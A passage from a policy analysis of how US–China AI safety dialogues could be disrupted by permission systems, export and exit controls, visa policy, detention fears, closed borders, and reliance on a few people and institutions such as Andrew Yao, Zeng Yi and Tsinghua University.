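
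Beijing could also have stopped these meetings if it had wanted to. A Chinese expert usually needs permission to take part in a dialogue with foreigners, even one that takes place in her own city. Practice varies, but the common route begins with her employer. At a university, the department and its party committee consider who is inviting her, what the subject is and what she plans to say. The university's foreign-affairs office checks the request against the rules on foreign contact. If the subject is sensitive, or foreign officials will attend, it may pass the request up to a ministry or local government. Many universities apply a similar procedure to online meetings. Retired officials may need to ask their old employers. For the armed forces one office, under the Central Military Commission, manages foreign contacts as a whole. (Travelling abroad takes a further permission.)

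In quiet periods, many administrators in this system decide separately, and they know the expert and have their own reasons to be helpful or nervous. One university may approve a workshop that another would refuse, so the approvals look fairly independent. But the party committees and foreign-affairs offices belong to hierarchies under the same leadership, which can instruct them all. CnAISDA, the network that presents itself abroad as China's AI safety institute, is made up of institutions inside this system. Approval can also disappear for a more local reason, such as the fall of the official who gave it.

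An outsider may never see the instruction. The expert writes that she is busy that week, or her university suggests meeting in the spring instead. A convener who receives three such letters knows that the meeting is off but very little about why.

### The autonomy dilemma

Herman Kraft, a political scientist at the University of the Philippines, described the underlying problem in a 2000 article, *The Autonomy Dilemma of Track Two Diplomacy in Southeast Asia*. The closer experts stay to their governments, the more likely officials are to listen to them and act on their advice, but the less free the experts are to criticise policy or explore ideas that officials dislike.

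Kraft was writing about regional security forums in which many of the research institutes had close ties to foreign ministries. One of them, the nominally private Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific, could not freely choose which scholars to admit. China joined in 1996 only after long argument about how people from Taiwan might take part. The dispute over Taiwan, which later stopped the eight official activities, had already shaped this forum of private experts.

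A convener can't have full influence and full insulation from government at once. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank that runs several Track 2 dialogues, told NPR that such talks need some government support on both sides to work. He thought they could "buy time" and prepare the ground for official engagement, but could not make up for a lack of leadership. According to KPBS, some participants find the Trump administration less engaged with the dialogues than its predecessors were. Government support can therefore shrink even if no one forbids the talks.

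Kimmel would like governments to work more closely with the AI dialogues by asking the experts for their knowledge and explaining which gaps they need filled. This seems a sensible way to get results, but a dialogue that officials openly use is a more attractive target for suspension. When relations turn bad, its participants may also find it harder to claim that they are only private citizens.

Because participants on both sides need permission, a convener's independence also offers only limited protection. An American convener may have a private endowment, a neutral venue and no contact with the White House, but the meeting still fails if the Chinese participants can't get approval.

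A purely technical workshop may be in the best position to stay open. Engineers comparing ways to test a model need officials to tolerate the meeting, but they don't need anyone to carry the results to a president. Such a workshop is useful to have in reserve, though it can't prepare an agreement as Beran's meetings did.

### The companies that would not meet the Commission

In July 2026 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission had trouble getting meetings on its first official trip to China since 2019, and the reasons are still open to dispute. Congress created the Commission in 2000 to report on the security effects of trade with China. Its vice chair, Mike Kuiken, said afterwards in the Commission's *U.S.-China Commission Returns from Fact-Finding Trip to China* (2026) that it had failed to secure many of the meetings it wanted, "including with some of China's leading technology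 companies". He called this "a data point". The companies that declined included Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, according to a second-hand account in World Journal's *美國會鷹派代表團隔7年訪中吃閉門羹 科技巨頭集體拒見* (roughly, "Tech giants all refuse to meet hawkish congressional delegation").

Beijing may have told the companies to refuse. Razdan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*, cites analysts who saw the decision as a sign that China is becoming more selective in its AI diplomacy. On this view, the leadership wants top-level talks on AI with the American government and sees little use in letting Congress's advisers look around the laboratories. Five large companies made the same choice in the same week, as one would expect if someone had instructed them to.

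But each company also had good reasons of its own, enough for a careful lawyer to advise the same course without a call from Beijing. The Commission recommends policy to Congress, and its 2025 report urged tighter export controls, which Wang (2026) complained about in *The Uninvited Inspectors*, on a Chinese state-run site. In the World Journal account, David Zhang, an analyst at the consultancy Trivium China, said that anything the companies told the Commission might appear out of context in its next annual report and help to justify new sanctions, while the Commission had no power to relax existing ones. The timing was also bad. That same week the White House accused Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, of secretly copying the abilities of an American model, and Treasury Secretary Bessent said that sanctions "will be on the table" for such cases, according to ICAS (2026), a bulletin from a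 Washington institute that studies US–China relations.

Either an instruction or each firm's own caution could explain the refusals, and the refusals alone do little to show which. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each of five firms would have refused with probability 0.8 without an instruction. All five would then refuse about a third of the time on their own and nearly always if instructed, so five refusals would multiply the odds of an instruction by only three. If each firm's probability were 0.3, five refusals would multiply the odds by about 400. The strength of the evidence therefore depends almost entirely on how nervous the firms already were, and that week they had reason to be very nervous. Companies facing the same threat can make the same choice without consulting each other, much as some of Knight and Leveson's students made the same mistakes.

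Other facts count against a general ban on contact. The delegation met Chinese officials, think tanks and some Chinese business representatives. The Chinese embassy in Washington welcomed the visit, according to World Journal's *暌違7年的中國行結束 USCC：致力每年至少一次訪華* (roughly, "China trip ends after a seven-year gap"). Samm Sacks, an American expert on Chinese technology, told NPR that she had joined several substantive Track 2 discussions on AI in Shanghai and Beijing that summer. But a narrower instruction could still have gone only to the big technology companies and covered only this delegation.

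If the same five firms were freely receiving other American visitors in July, the problem probably lay with the Commission. If several of them accepted the Commission's invitation and then withdrew on the same day, that would look much more like an order. Without such details, an analyst can only guess whether the episode reflected central control.

One trip in seven years is not yet a channel, but Kuiken wants to return at least once a year. If he tries, later refusals or acceptances may answer some of these questions.

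### Washington's own rules

American officials also need permission, and the law forbids some contact outright. According to the Pentagon's report, Congress limits all the department's exchanges with China. The limits date from the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2000, which bars exchanges that would create a national security risk by exposing the Chinese military to sensitive subjects such as nuclear operations. The act exempts search and rescue and humanitarian work.

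The best-known rule for science is the Wolf amendment, which Congressman Frank Wolf wrote in 2011 and Congress has repeated in later spending acts. It bars NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from spending money on bilateral work with China unless a law specifically allows the work or the agency certifies in advance that it meets certain security conditions. In May 2011 the head of the White House office, John Holdren, took part in talks with Chinese officials anyway. Congress's auditors found that his office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on the talks. The Justice Department disagreed, arguing that Congress can't use a spending act to stop the president's representatives from conducting diplomacy.

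Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, runs that office. The amendment does not cover the Treasury, which leads the AI dialogue on the American side. The choice of lead department affects which legal restrictions apply to a channel, whether or not anyone chose the Treasury for that reason.

Since April 2025, US law has barred Chinese citizens from the non-public areas of the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, unless the government grants a waiver. The Energy Department also forbids its staff and contractors to join Chinese government programmes that recruit foreign talent. A visiting Chinese scientist and a Livermore researcher could still meet at a conference, but they would need a waiver to work together at the laboratory. These restrictions matter for AI because people at these laboratories know the most about whether a model could help someone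 build a nuclear weapon.

The government influences researchers elsewhere through their grants. A university scientist with NASA money can't use it for bilateral work with Chinese institutions. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 requires agencies to deny research money to people who take part in "malign" foreign talent programmes. Some states add restrictions. Florida requires its public universities to get a state board's approval before making agreements with Chinese institutions.

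People can also apply such rules more widely than Congress wrote them. In 2013 the organisers of a conference on distant planets, at a NASA centre in California, turned away Chinese scientists, citing the law. No official in Washington had ordered this, but the organisers were cautious, much as Zhang thinks the Chinese companies were. Wolf himself objected that the organisers had misread the law, since it covered bilateral work and this was an international meeting. NASA reversed the decision.

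Two proposals in Congress would have gone further, but neither had become law by the end of 2025. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, which would prohibit Americans from carrying out AI research with a wide range of Chinese institutions. It targets AI development, but a joint test of a safety method might well count as research. The bill went to the Judiciary Committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless it passes first. Later in 2025 the House of Representatives attached the SAFE Research Act to its annual defence bill, which would have denied federal science funding to researchers who had recently collaborated with certain Chinese institutions. Negotiators left the measure out of the final act in December, though its sponsors can try again each year.

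Even together, the existing rules don't give Washington as much control over these channels as Beijing has. No American office has to approve a professor's conversation with a Chinese colleague, and if she has no federal grant, she may not need anyone's permission. The law behind most economic sanctions exempts personal communication that transfers nothing of value. The Treasury could still sanction a Chinese convener, which would make it hard for an American foundation to pay for that convener's workshops, but it would have to sanction each organisation separately.

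The Chinese leadership could close nearly every channel from its side if it were willing to lose the ones it finds useful. The US government would find it much harder to ban all conversation, though it has more direct control over who may enter the country.

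## What if the participants cannot cross the border?

A Chinese engineer invited to an AI safety workshop in San Francisco may have her employer's approval to take part and still not get there. Officials in Beijing may refuse to let her leave China, or the American consulate may refuse her a visa. There may be no flight, or she may worry that federal agents will question her when she lands.

Different parties control these four barriers. The home state imposes exit control, which requires its own people to get permission before travelling abroad, and the host state issues the entry visa. Either government can create a fear of detention with a single arrest, and may find that fear hard to remove. A government's order, an airline's decision or an epidemic can stop flights. If the convener moves the workshop to Geneva, the engineer no longer needs an American visa, but she still needs permission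 to leave China.

### Who may leave China

Beijing has restricted foreign travel for years by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state firms, and state-owned companies often hold their senior executives' passports. Engineers at private AI companies had more freedom. Some had to report their trips, but they didn't necessarily need approval.

This began to change in early 2025, when staff at DeepSeek, whose R1 model had just startled its American competitors, started handing in their passports. In March, Beijing reportedly advised AI executives against travelling to the United States, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*. The advice was not binding and covered only the United States. According to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, the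 reasons reported at the time were that researchers might leak technical secrets, American companies might acquire valuable inventions, and the United States might detain an executive as leverage.

The controls reported in May 2026 went further. *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg story published by The Straits Times, reported that leading AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed approval before travelling abroad. Officials had notified founders, researchers and executives chosen for their importance to the country rather than just their rank or employer. In late September, Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips, which gives executives a strong reason to return if their families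 have to stay behind.

Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and Beijing has not confirmed them. It is unclear how many people the controls cover, and the September report names nobody who was refused permission to travel. The Next Web describes engineers across the industry surrendering their passports, which is a stronger claim than Bloomberg's. The basic account is still credible because the controls would extend a practice that Beijing already uses for state employees. While reviewing Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, the authorities had also reportedly stopped two of its leaders from leaving China. heise online's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* identifies them as the chief executive, Xiao Hong, and the chief researcher, Ji Yichao.

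These controls apply to a person rather than a meeting, so an engineer on the list needs permission for both a workshop in Geneva and a conference in Singapore, whoever is paying and whoever else is attending. Several dialogues that rely on the same laboratory staff could lose those participants in the same month.

The meetings might go ahead anyway, because law professors and retired ambassadors are less likely to be on the list of people who cannot travel. The organisers would count these meetings as successes, even though nobody in the room had trained or tested a leading Chinese model. Technical exchange would suffer most, and nobody could see that loss from a calendar of dialogues.

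### When a conversation counts as an export

Beijing has also tightened the law on what a Chinese engineer may share with foreigners. State Council Order 837, a regulation on investment abroad, took effect on 1 July 2026. Freshfields' *PRC's First Overarching Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026) explains that Article 13 of the order extends the existing ban on exporting controlled technology to indirect transfers. These include sending technical staff abroad, organising people to work there, and giving technical guidance or training across borders. The article can apply even when nobody is investing money. But it covers only restricted technology, as the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* also notes.

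A panel discussion of published papers should therefore be safe, but it might not be safe for Chinese engineers to spend a week teaching foreign colleagues to use an unreleased testing tool. Moving the lessons online wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because the regulation also covers remote technical help, according to Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion*.

Order 841, in force since 15 September, added a penalty that matters more to travellers. Under Article 4, translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), the commerce ministry and other departments can bar a Chinese citizen from leaving if she has broken export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The article's other exit bans last between six months and three years, but this one has no set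 length. Under Article 6, officials need not tell her about the ban if doing so could affect national security, so she might first learn of it at the airport.

China's immigration authority says the order does not restrict normal travel. In Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026), an unnamed professor at China People's Police University argues that the technology clause doesn't target academic exchange, because it requires both a violation and a possible danger. In *841 号令深度解读* (roughly, "Order 841 in depth"), the Chinese lawyers 宋 and 管 (2026) also find that the order adds no general requirement to get approval before leaving the country.

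They seem to be right about the text, but officials will have wide discretion in applying it. In ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026), Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University, warned that Beijing now defines national security so broadly that people could easily face bans without even the procedural protections in the text. The National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* (2026) points out that the order doesn't explain when someone counts as a danger to technological security, and that officials had issued no guidance.

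The exit ban and the reported approval list are separate. An engineer who isn't on the list could still face a ban, and an engineer could be on the list without having broken any rule.

China may soon treat more conduct as a violation. On 16 October its Commerce Ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its export-control catalogue, including the weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) and source code of products above certain performance thresholds. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that one criterion would be having at least 2 trillion parameters, and another would be ranking in the world's top ten on measures such as performance and safety.

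The draft has exceptions that would help a dialogue. According to the ministry's comments in Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the controls would not cover published and open-source work, and exports involved in setting international standards, or in joint research that uses overseas resources, would need only registration. An interim requirement to register exports took effect immediately. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), it applies when a company sells or licenses a listed technology abroad or passes control of it to a foreigner. Workshop talks are not among these cases, though the ministry can add others later.

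The ministry's examples of dangerous technology include one that lets AI write and modify malicious code by itself. Safety researchers in both countries test for that ability, and both governments have good reason to want the results compared. But a Chinese engineer would be wise to ask a lawyer before describing an unpublished test, and a cautious lawyer might advise her not to travel.

### Visas and sanctions lists

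Until 2018, senior Chinese scholars of international relations could visit the United States fairly easily, many of them on ten-year visas. Then the FBI began questioning some of them on suspicion of helping Chinese intelligence agencies. The New York Times reported in April 2019 that as many as 30 had lost their visas, or had them put under review, in about a year. In January 2018, agents at Los Angeles airport crossed out the visa in the passport of Zhu Feng, of Nanjing University, as he waited to fly home. Wu Baiyi, who directed the Institute of American Studies at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, lost his visa after attending an event at the Carter Center in Atlanta.

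Some of the suspicions may have been justified. But many of these scholars regularly attended unofficial dialogues, and Americans wanted them there because they knew how Chinese officials thought and could report back to those officials. The same closeness to the Chinese state made the FBI suspicious of them.

President Trump's Proclamation 10043, issued in May 2020, bars Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of putting civilian technology to military use. By September the State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas, and President Biden later left the proclamation in force. It covers student and exchange visas, but most people attend a two-day conference on a business-visitor visa, so it does more to prevent long research stays than short workshops. Many of the friendships that dialogues later rely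 on begin during long stays.

American visa policy became harder to predict in 2025. In May Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. In August Trump said that 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome. Someone planning a workshop six months ahead couldn't know which attitude a consular officer would take. Visa trouble was also one reason NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, added a second site in Mexico City that year.

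China also keeps out foreign experts. In March 2021, in response to European Union sanctions over Xinjiang, it sanctioned individual scholars and MERICS, a Berlin research institute that studies China. In April 2023 it sanctioned the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank that had given an award to Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen. It also restricted Chinese institutions from working with Hudson. A sanction like that can end a dialogue, wherever the participants meet, by removing the institution that convenes it. Order 841 now requires immigration officers to enforce any entry ban that comes with being on a sanctions list.

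An expert who isn't on a list usually needs someone in China to invite her. Order 841 makes the inviter responsible for the truth of the invitation, and the National Law Review reports fines of up to 50,000 yuan for organisations that issue false ones. Honest hosts face little risk, but the rule gives a nervous university another reason to leave the hosting to someone else.

When one government restricts visas, the other can retaliate. In July 2020 the United States ordered China to close its consulate in Houston, and within days China ordered the United States to close its consulate in Chengdu. Both consulates had issued visas. In a worse dispute, both countries could become unusable as venues in the same week, even though different governments control them.

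### The fear of not coming home

On 10 December 2018, Chinese state security officers detained Michael Kovrig in Beijing. Kovrig was a Canadian diplomat on leave who worked for the International Crisis Group, which tries to prevent wars, and his job included talking to Chinese experts. Nine days earlier, Canada had arrested Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of Huawei, at the request of the United States. China also detained the Canadian businessman Michael Spavor, and released both men in September 2021, when Meng was allowed to go home.

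In January 2019 more than 140 scholars and former diplomats signed an open letter to Xi Jinping asking him to free the two men. They wrote that they would now have to be more cautious about travelling to China and dealing with people there, and that this would mean less dialogue and more distrust. Many of the signatories took part in this kind of exchange, so they were describing their own plans, though the letter doesn't prove that any of them cancelled a trip.

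The risk on any one trip is small, since millions of foreigners visit China every year without trouble. Detentions still frighten dialogue participants because the people detained resemble them. In 2026 Chinese authorities arrested Min Zin, a US citizen and expert on Myanmar, on allegations of endangering national security. The US government considers his detention wrongful, according to Outlook India's *Why China Is Tightening Exit Rules For Citizens Travelling Abroad*.

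China can also keep a foreigner in the country without locking him up. Its exit and entry law, in force since 2013, lets the authorities stop foreign criminal suspects and defendants from leaving. In July 2025 American newspapers reported that China had prevented an employee of the US Patent and Trademark Office from going home after a private visit.

Chinese researchers who live abroad are often good go-betweens, because they know both languages and both scientific communities. But they have a related worry, which is that China might not let them leave again after a workshop in Shanghai. The Soviet authorities did this to the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa, who worked at Cambridge, when he went home for a visit in 1934. He didn't see Cambridge again until 1966.

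Chinese visitors to the United States worry about being questioned, and Zhu's experience suggests they have reason to. Some also worry about arrest. Meeting in a third country removes only part of that risk. Canada arrested Meng at the request of the United States while she was changing planes in Vancouver, and Switzerland and Singapore also have extradition treaties with the United States. A law professor probably doesn't need to think about this, but an executive might if the US government has accused their company of stealing technology.

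### Closed borders

China barred most foreigners from entering on 28 March 2020 and didn't end quarantine for arrivals until 8 January 2023. In 2021 it also stopped issuing passports for trips that officials considered non-essential. Flights between China and the United States fell from hundreds a week to a few dozen at most. For almost three years one cause blocked travel in both directions, and having many conveners and funders didn't protect the dialogues from it.

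Some of the work moved online. American and Chinese defence officials held their yearly policy talks by secure video link in September 2021, and the two militaries held their maritime safety talks the same way that December. The Brookings–Tsinghua talks on AI and security, which had begun only months before the border closed, survived the pandemic. But either side could still stay away from an online meeting. In December 2020, the Chinese side failed to appear for an online round of the maritime talks after a disagreement over the agenda.

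Video calls are also a poor place to try out an idea. Participants can't tell who else is listening or recording, and they have no informal time together, such as a dinner, to take back a careless remark. Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington, so someone always has to join early or late, and what would be a two-day meeting in person tends to last two hours. The platform can be a weakness too. In December 2020 American prosecutors charged a Zoom employee based in China with helping to shut down online meetings that commemorated the Tiananmen massacre.

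Visits took a lot of effort after the border closed. Wang Jisi of Peking University went to Washington in early 2022, and Scott Kennedy, whose think tank runs several Track 2 dialogues, travelled to China that autumn and went through quarantine. Both were among the first in their field to make the trip since the closure, and afterwards they jointly argued for more in-person visits.

Governments sometimes disagree about whether a travel barrier exists. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. The two countries paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to restart them in August 2022, Russia refused. It argued that sanctions imposed after its invasion of Ukraine had closed Western airspace to Russian aircraft and made visas harder to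 get. As a result, it said, Russian inspectors could not reach the United States, while American inspectors could still reach Russia.

The United States replied that nothing prevented Russian inspectors from coming. The flight bans were real, and a Russian planner might sincerely have worried about them, but the treaty had its own provisions for inspectors' visas and aircraft, and a joint commission for settling disputes. The commission was due to meet that November in Cairo, which Russians could still easily reach. Russia called off the meeting a day before it was due to begin. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, for reasons that went well beyond travel.

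So travel was probably not the main obstacle. A government can blame flights or visas for a missed meeting to avoid admitting that it would rather not meet. Offering to solve the travel problem is an easy way to check whether travel is the real reason. If the other side turns down a waiver for its aircraft and a meeting in a city it can reach, it probably has another reason for staying away.

### What each venue avoids

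The table shows which barriers can stop a US–China meeting at each kind of venue.

| Venue | Entry visa | Exit control | Fear of detention | Closed border or no flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Washington can keep the Chinese out | Beijing can keep the Chinese at home | Can deter the Chinese | Stops the meeting |
| China | Beijing can keep the Americans out | Rarely a problem | Can deter the Americans, and Chinese who live abroad | Stops the meeting |
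| Third country | Neither rival controls it, but the host must admit both sides | Beijing can keep the Chinese at home | Weaker, though US arrest warrants may still apply | Stops the meeting if China's border is closed, but not if only direct flights have ended |
| Online | Avoided | Avoided | Mostly avoided, though someone may be recording | Avoided |

Exit control is "rarely a problem" for meetings in China because most Americans don't need permission to go there. But since November 2024 Texas has barred employees of its state agencies and public universities from travelling to China for work, so a computer scientist at the University of Texas can't attend a workshop in Beijing as part of her job. Washington can impose exit control too, as it has since September 2017 by requiring Americans to get special permission to use their passports for travel to North Korea. If it did the same for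 China and also refused visas to Chinese participants, the two sides could still meet in Geneva.

Exit control alone closes venues in the United States and third countries. If Beijing also refuses visas to Americans, no in-person venue is left. The two measures form a minimal cut set of size two, but they may not be independent, because the same government controls both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Beijing stops its experts from travelling in three years out of ten and refuses visas to Americans in one year out of ten. If the two decisions were independent, they would coincide in 3 per cent of years. If Beijing refused visas only in years when it also kept its own experts at home, they would coincide in 10 per cent.

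Online meetings escape all four barriers, but the Chinese participants still need approval to take part, and the rules on technology transfer still apply.

China may also keep adding engineers to its list while continuing to welcome foreigners. Conveners would then find it easiest to hold technical workshops in Beijing or Shanghai, which would be sensible for any single workshop. After a few years, though, most in-person contact with Chinese laboratory staff might depend on Chinese visas, Chinese hosts and foreigners' willingness to travel to China. One arrest like Kovrig's could then keep foreigners away from several workshops at once.

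## Do the channels rest on the same people and organisations?

Border controls stop people by category, but a channel can also fail because it loses one particular person. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, born in 1946, is the only person in China to have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He has signed all five IDAIS statements, is an adviser to the main international report on AI risks, and is one of CnAISDA's leaders. If he retired, fell ill or lost his government's trust, all three would lose him at once.

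Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, describe the small group he belongs to. Its other prominent members are:

- Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean who advises the State Council, China's cabinet
- Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who heads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy
- Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who also directs an AI safety institute in Beijing
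- Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua.

### Who appears on which list

The table compares six sets of names. IDAIS and the Brookings–Tsinghua talks are dialogues. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a review of the evidence, chaired by the Canadian Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, with advisers from many countries. CnAISDA names its leaders on its website. The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI worked in 2023 and 2024. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", published in *Science* in 2024, supplies the names in the last column. Writing an article together takes months of correspondence, so its list of names shows who can work with whom, even though an article isn't a channel.

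| Person | IDAIS statements signed, 2023–25 (of 4) | Safety Report 2026 | Brookings–Tsinghua | CnAISDA | UN advisory body | *Science* article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | 4 | Adviser | – | Leader | – | Author |
| Zeng Yi | 3 | Panel member | – | Leader | Member | – |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | 3 or 4 | Adviser | – | – | – | Author |
| Xue Lan | 3 | – | – | Leader | – | Author |
| Fu Ying | 3 | – | Heads the host centre | Spokeswoman | – | – |
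| Xu Wei, Wei Kai | 1 each | – | – | Leaders | – | – |
| Gao Qiqi | 1 | – | – | – | – | Author |
| Yoshua Bengio | 4 | Chair | – | Not applicable | – | Author |
| Stuart Russell | 4 | Adviser | – | Not applicable | – | Author |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 3 | Adviser | – | Not applicable | – | Author |
| Gillian Hadfield | 4 | – | – | Not applicable | – | Author |

The IDAIS figures come from IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, which does not list Zhang as a signatory of the 2024 Venice statement. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page on the research group FAR.AI's website, does list him, so his total is uncertain.

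The four founders of IDAIS (Yao, Zhang, Bengio and Russell) signed a fifth statement in London in April 2026, so they were still central to the series two and a half years after it began. The table stops at 2025 because Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names only those four in its text.

### Taking names away

Yao and Zeng each appear in four of the six columns, more than anyone else. The next table shows how many Chinese participants each channel has, how many would be left without Yao and Zeng, and how many without Zhang as well. The last column separately leaves out everyone with a listed post at Tsinghua.

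| Channel | Chinese participants listed | Without Yao and Zeng | Without Yao, Zeng and Zhang | Without Tsinghua |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, first four statements | 25 | 23 | 22 | 18 |
| Safety Report 2026, advisers and panel | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brookings–Tsinghua | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| CnAISDA | 7 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| UN advisory body | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| *Science* article | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The Brookings–Tsinghua talks are private, so their row includes only the two Chinese participants with the most public roles, Fu and her deputy director, Xiao Qian. The CnAISDA row includes Fu, although the website doesn't mention her.

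If Yao and Zeng were lost, each of the six channels would still have at least one Chinese participant. Losing Zhang as well would leave the Safety Report with none, but losing Xue or Fu instead of Zhang would not empty any channel. Even if all five were lost, only the Safety Report would have no Chinese participants. At least on paper, then, no two or three people form a minimal cut set for the six channels together.

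The channels depend more on Tsinghua than on any individual. Its people are in five of the six channels, and without them the Brookings talks would have no Chinese side. Its reach is probably wider than the listed posts show. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory and helps lead CnAISDA, has also held a chair at Tsinghua. Yao is dean of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which helped host IDAIS in 2025.

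This makes Zeng harder to replace than Yao, although they appear in the same number of columns. Each of Yao's four channels includes at least one Tsinghua colleague who could pass on a message. Zeng works elsewhere, and he would be the only Chinese adviser left on the Safety Report if Tsinghua withdrew.

The six channels are also among the best known, and prominent people tend to be invited to prominent events, so a wider sample might show less overlap. Some of the other evidence, though, shows the same overlap as the table. Singapore's 2025 conference on AI safety research drew over 100 experts from 11 countries, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, but Bengio, Russell, Xue and Zhang all sat on its small planning committee. In March 2026 Bengio, Russell and Zeng signed a declaration from The Elders, a group of former heads of state and other senior figures. One of its members,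 former Irish president Mary Robinson, had signed the IDAIS statement in Venice. Zeng chaired the opening ceremony of a new research network, AIR Net (2025), with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who had signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai. Zeng and Xue were also the Chinese panellists at US senator Bernie Sanders's public discussion of AI risks in April 2026, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

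But there are people outside this circle. In May 2026, Xiao invited three Chinese guests with long experience of Track 2 dialogues onto a Tsinghua CISS podcast, *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026). They came from Tongji University, Fudan University and Alibaba's research arm, and none of them is in the tables. An American non-profit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), held a Track 2 dialogue on biosecurity in Beijing in November 2025 with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, not Tsinghua, as its partner. The UN General Assembly appointed a 40-member scientific panel on AI in February 2026, and its two Chinese members, Song Haitao and Wang Jian, appear in none of the columns above.

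### The Western names

Bengio, Russell (Berkeley) and Hinton (University of Toronto) each appear in three columns. Without them, every channel would still have Western participants. The Safety Report would lose its chairman and IDAIS two of its founders, but both channels have many other Western members.

Two of the three are Canadian, which limits what they could do in a US–China crisis, since neither can speak for the US government. But Bengio could still go to China if the United States stopped its citizens from travelling there or China refused visas to Americans.

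The Americans in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks are a separate group from the American scientists in IDAIS. Ryan Hass, David Edelman and Colin Kahl are former officials who write about security, and none of them has signed an IDAIS statement. On the Chinese side, Fu takes part in both channels. A quarrel that drove away the American scientists might not affect the American security experts, but both groups depend partly on Fu and Tsinghua to reach people in Beijing.

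Hass, Edelman and Kahl all worked in the White House under Barack Obama, a connection the table doesn't show. It probably gave them easier access to the Biden administration than they have to Trump's, so one election could weaken all three links to Washington at once. A Republican with similar experience would be more useful to the dialogue now than a fourth expert from the Obama years.

### One address and one telephone number

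CnAISDA appeared in February 2025 at an event during the Paris AI Action Summit. Britain and the United States had each set up a new government body to test advanced models and deal with foreign counterparts. China instead joined existing institutions into a network, which is also the literal meaning of the body's Chinese name. Singer and colleagues describe three kinds of member:

- universities, above all Tsinghua
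- research centres with government backing, such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI)
- research groups under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

Several institutions in Beijing and Shanghai had been competing to become China's national safety institute, and the network spared the government from choosing among them. The network's main job is to represent China abroad. It doesn't test models, though several of its members do.

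CnAISDA is a network of many institutions and could lose one and carry on with research, but it relies on something close to a single institution to answer foreigners. Its listed address and telephone number are both at Tsinghua. Xue's institute at Tsinghua and Yao's in Shanghai hosted the launch. Later in 2025, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* described CnAISDA as having no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. The British institute, by contrast, started with £50 million a year and now has over 100 staff.

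How much this matters depends on whether foreign governments keep up their other contacts in China. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the ministry's research academy existed before CnAISDA and have their own contacts abroad. If Tsinghua had to stop answering, a British or American official who already knew people at the laboratory could call them directly, but one who had relied on CnAISDA and let the older contacts lapse would have nobody to call. The network's launch made it easy for foreign governments to create a single point of failure, though it did not create one by itself.

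The body's standing with the Chinese government is also uncertain. Fu wrote that it had government support, and an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's main economic planner, has confirmed this, according to AI Frontiers. Nobody has said publicly which ministry, if any, gives it instructions, so a foreign counterpart could only guess whose approval the channel depends on.

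### Conveners and hosts

The work of convening, which includes finding interpreters and keeping in touch between meetings, often falls to very small organisations.

The Safe AI Forum, which Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk founded, organises IDAIS. It works with a different host each time: the Berggruen Institute in Venice, Yao's institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory in Shanghai, and an Oxford University institute in London. This rotation protects the series against the loss of any one host, but not against the loss of the Forum itself. Tsinghua University reports that Heide led a delegation to Beijing in March 2026, about a month before the London meeting, to see Yao and his colleagues. If the Forum closed, someone else would have to rebuild that relationship.

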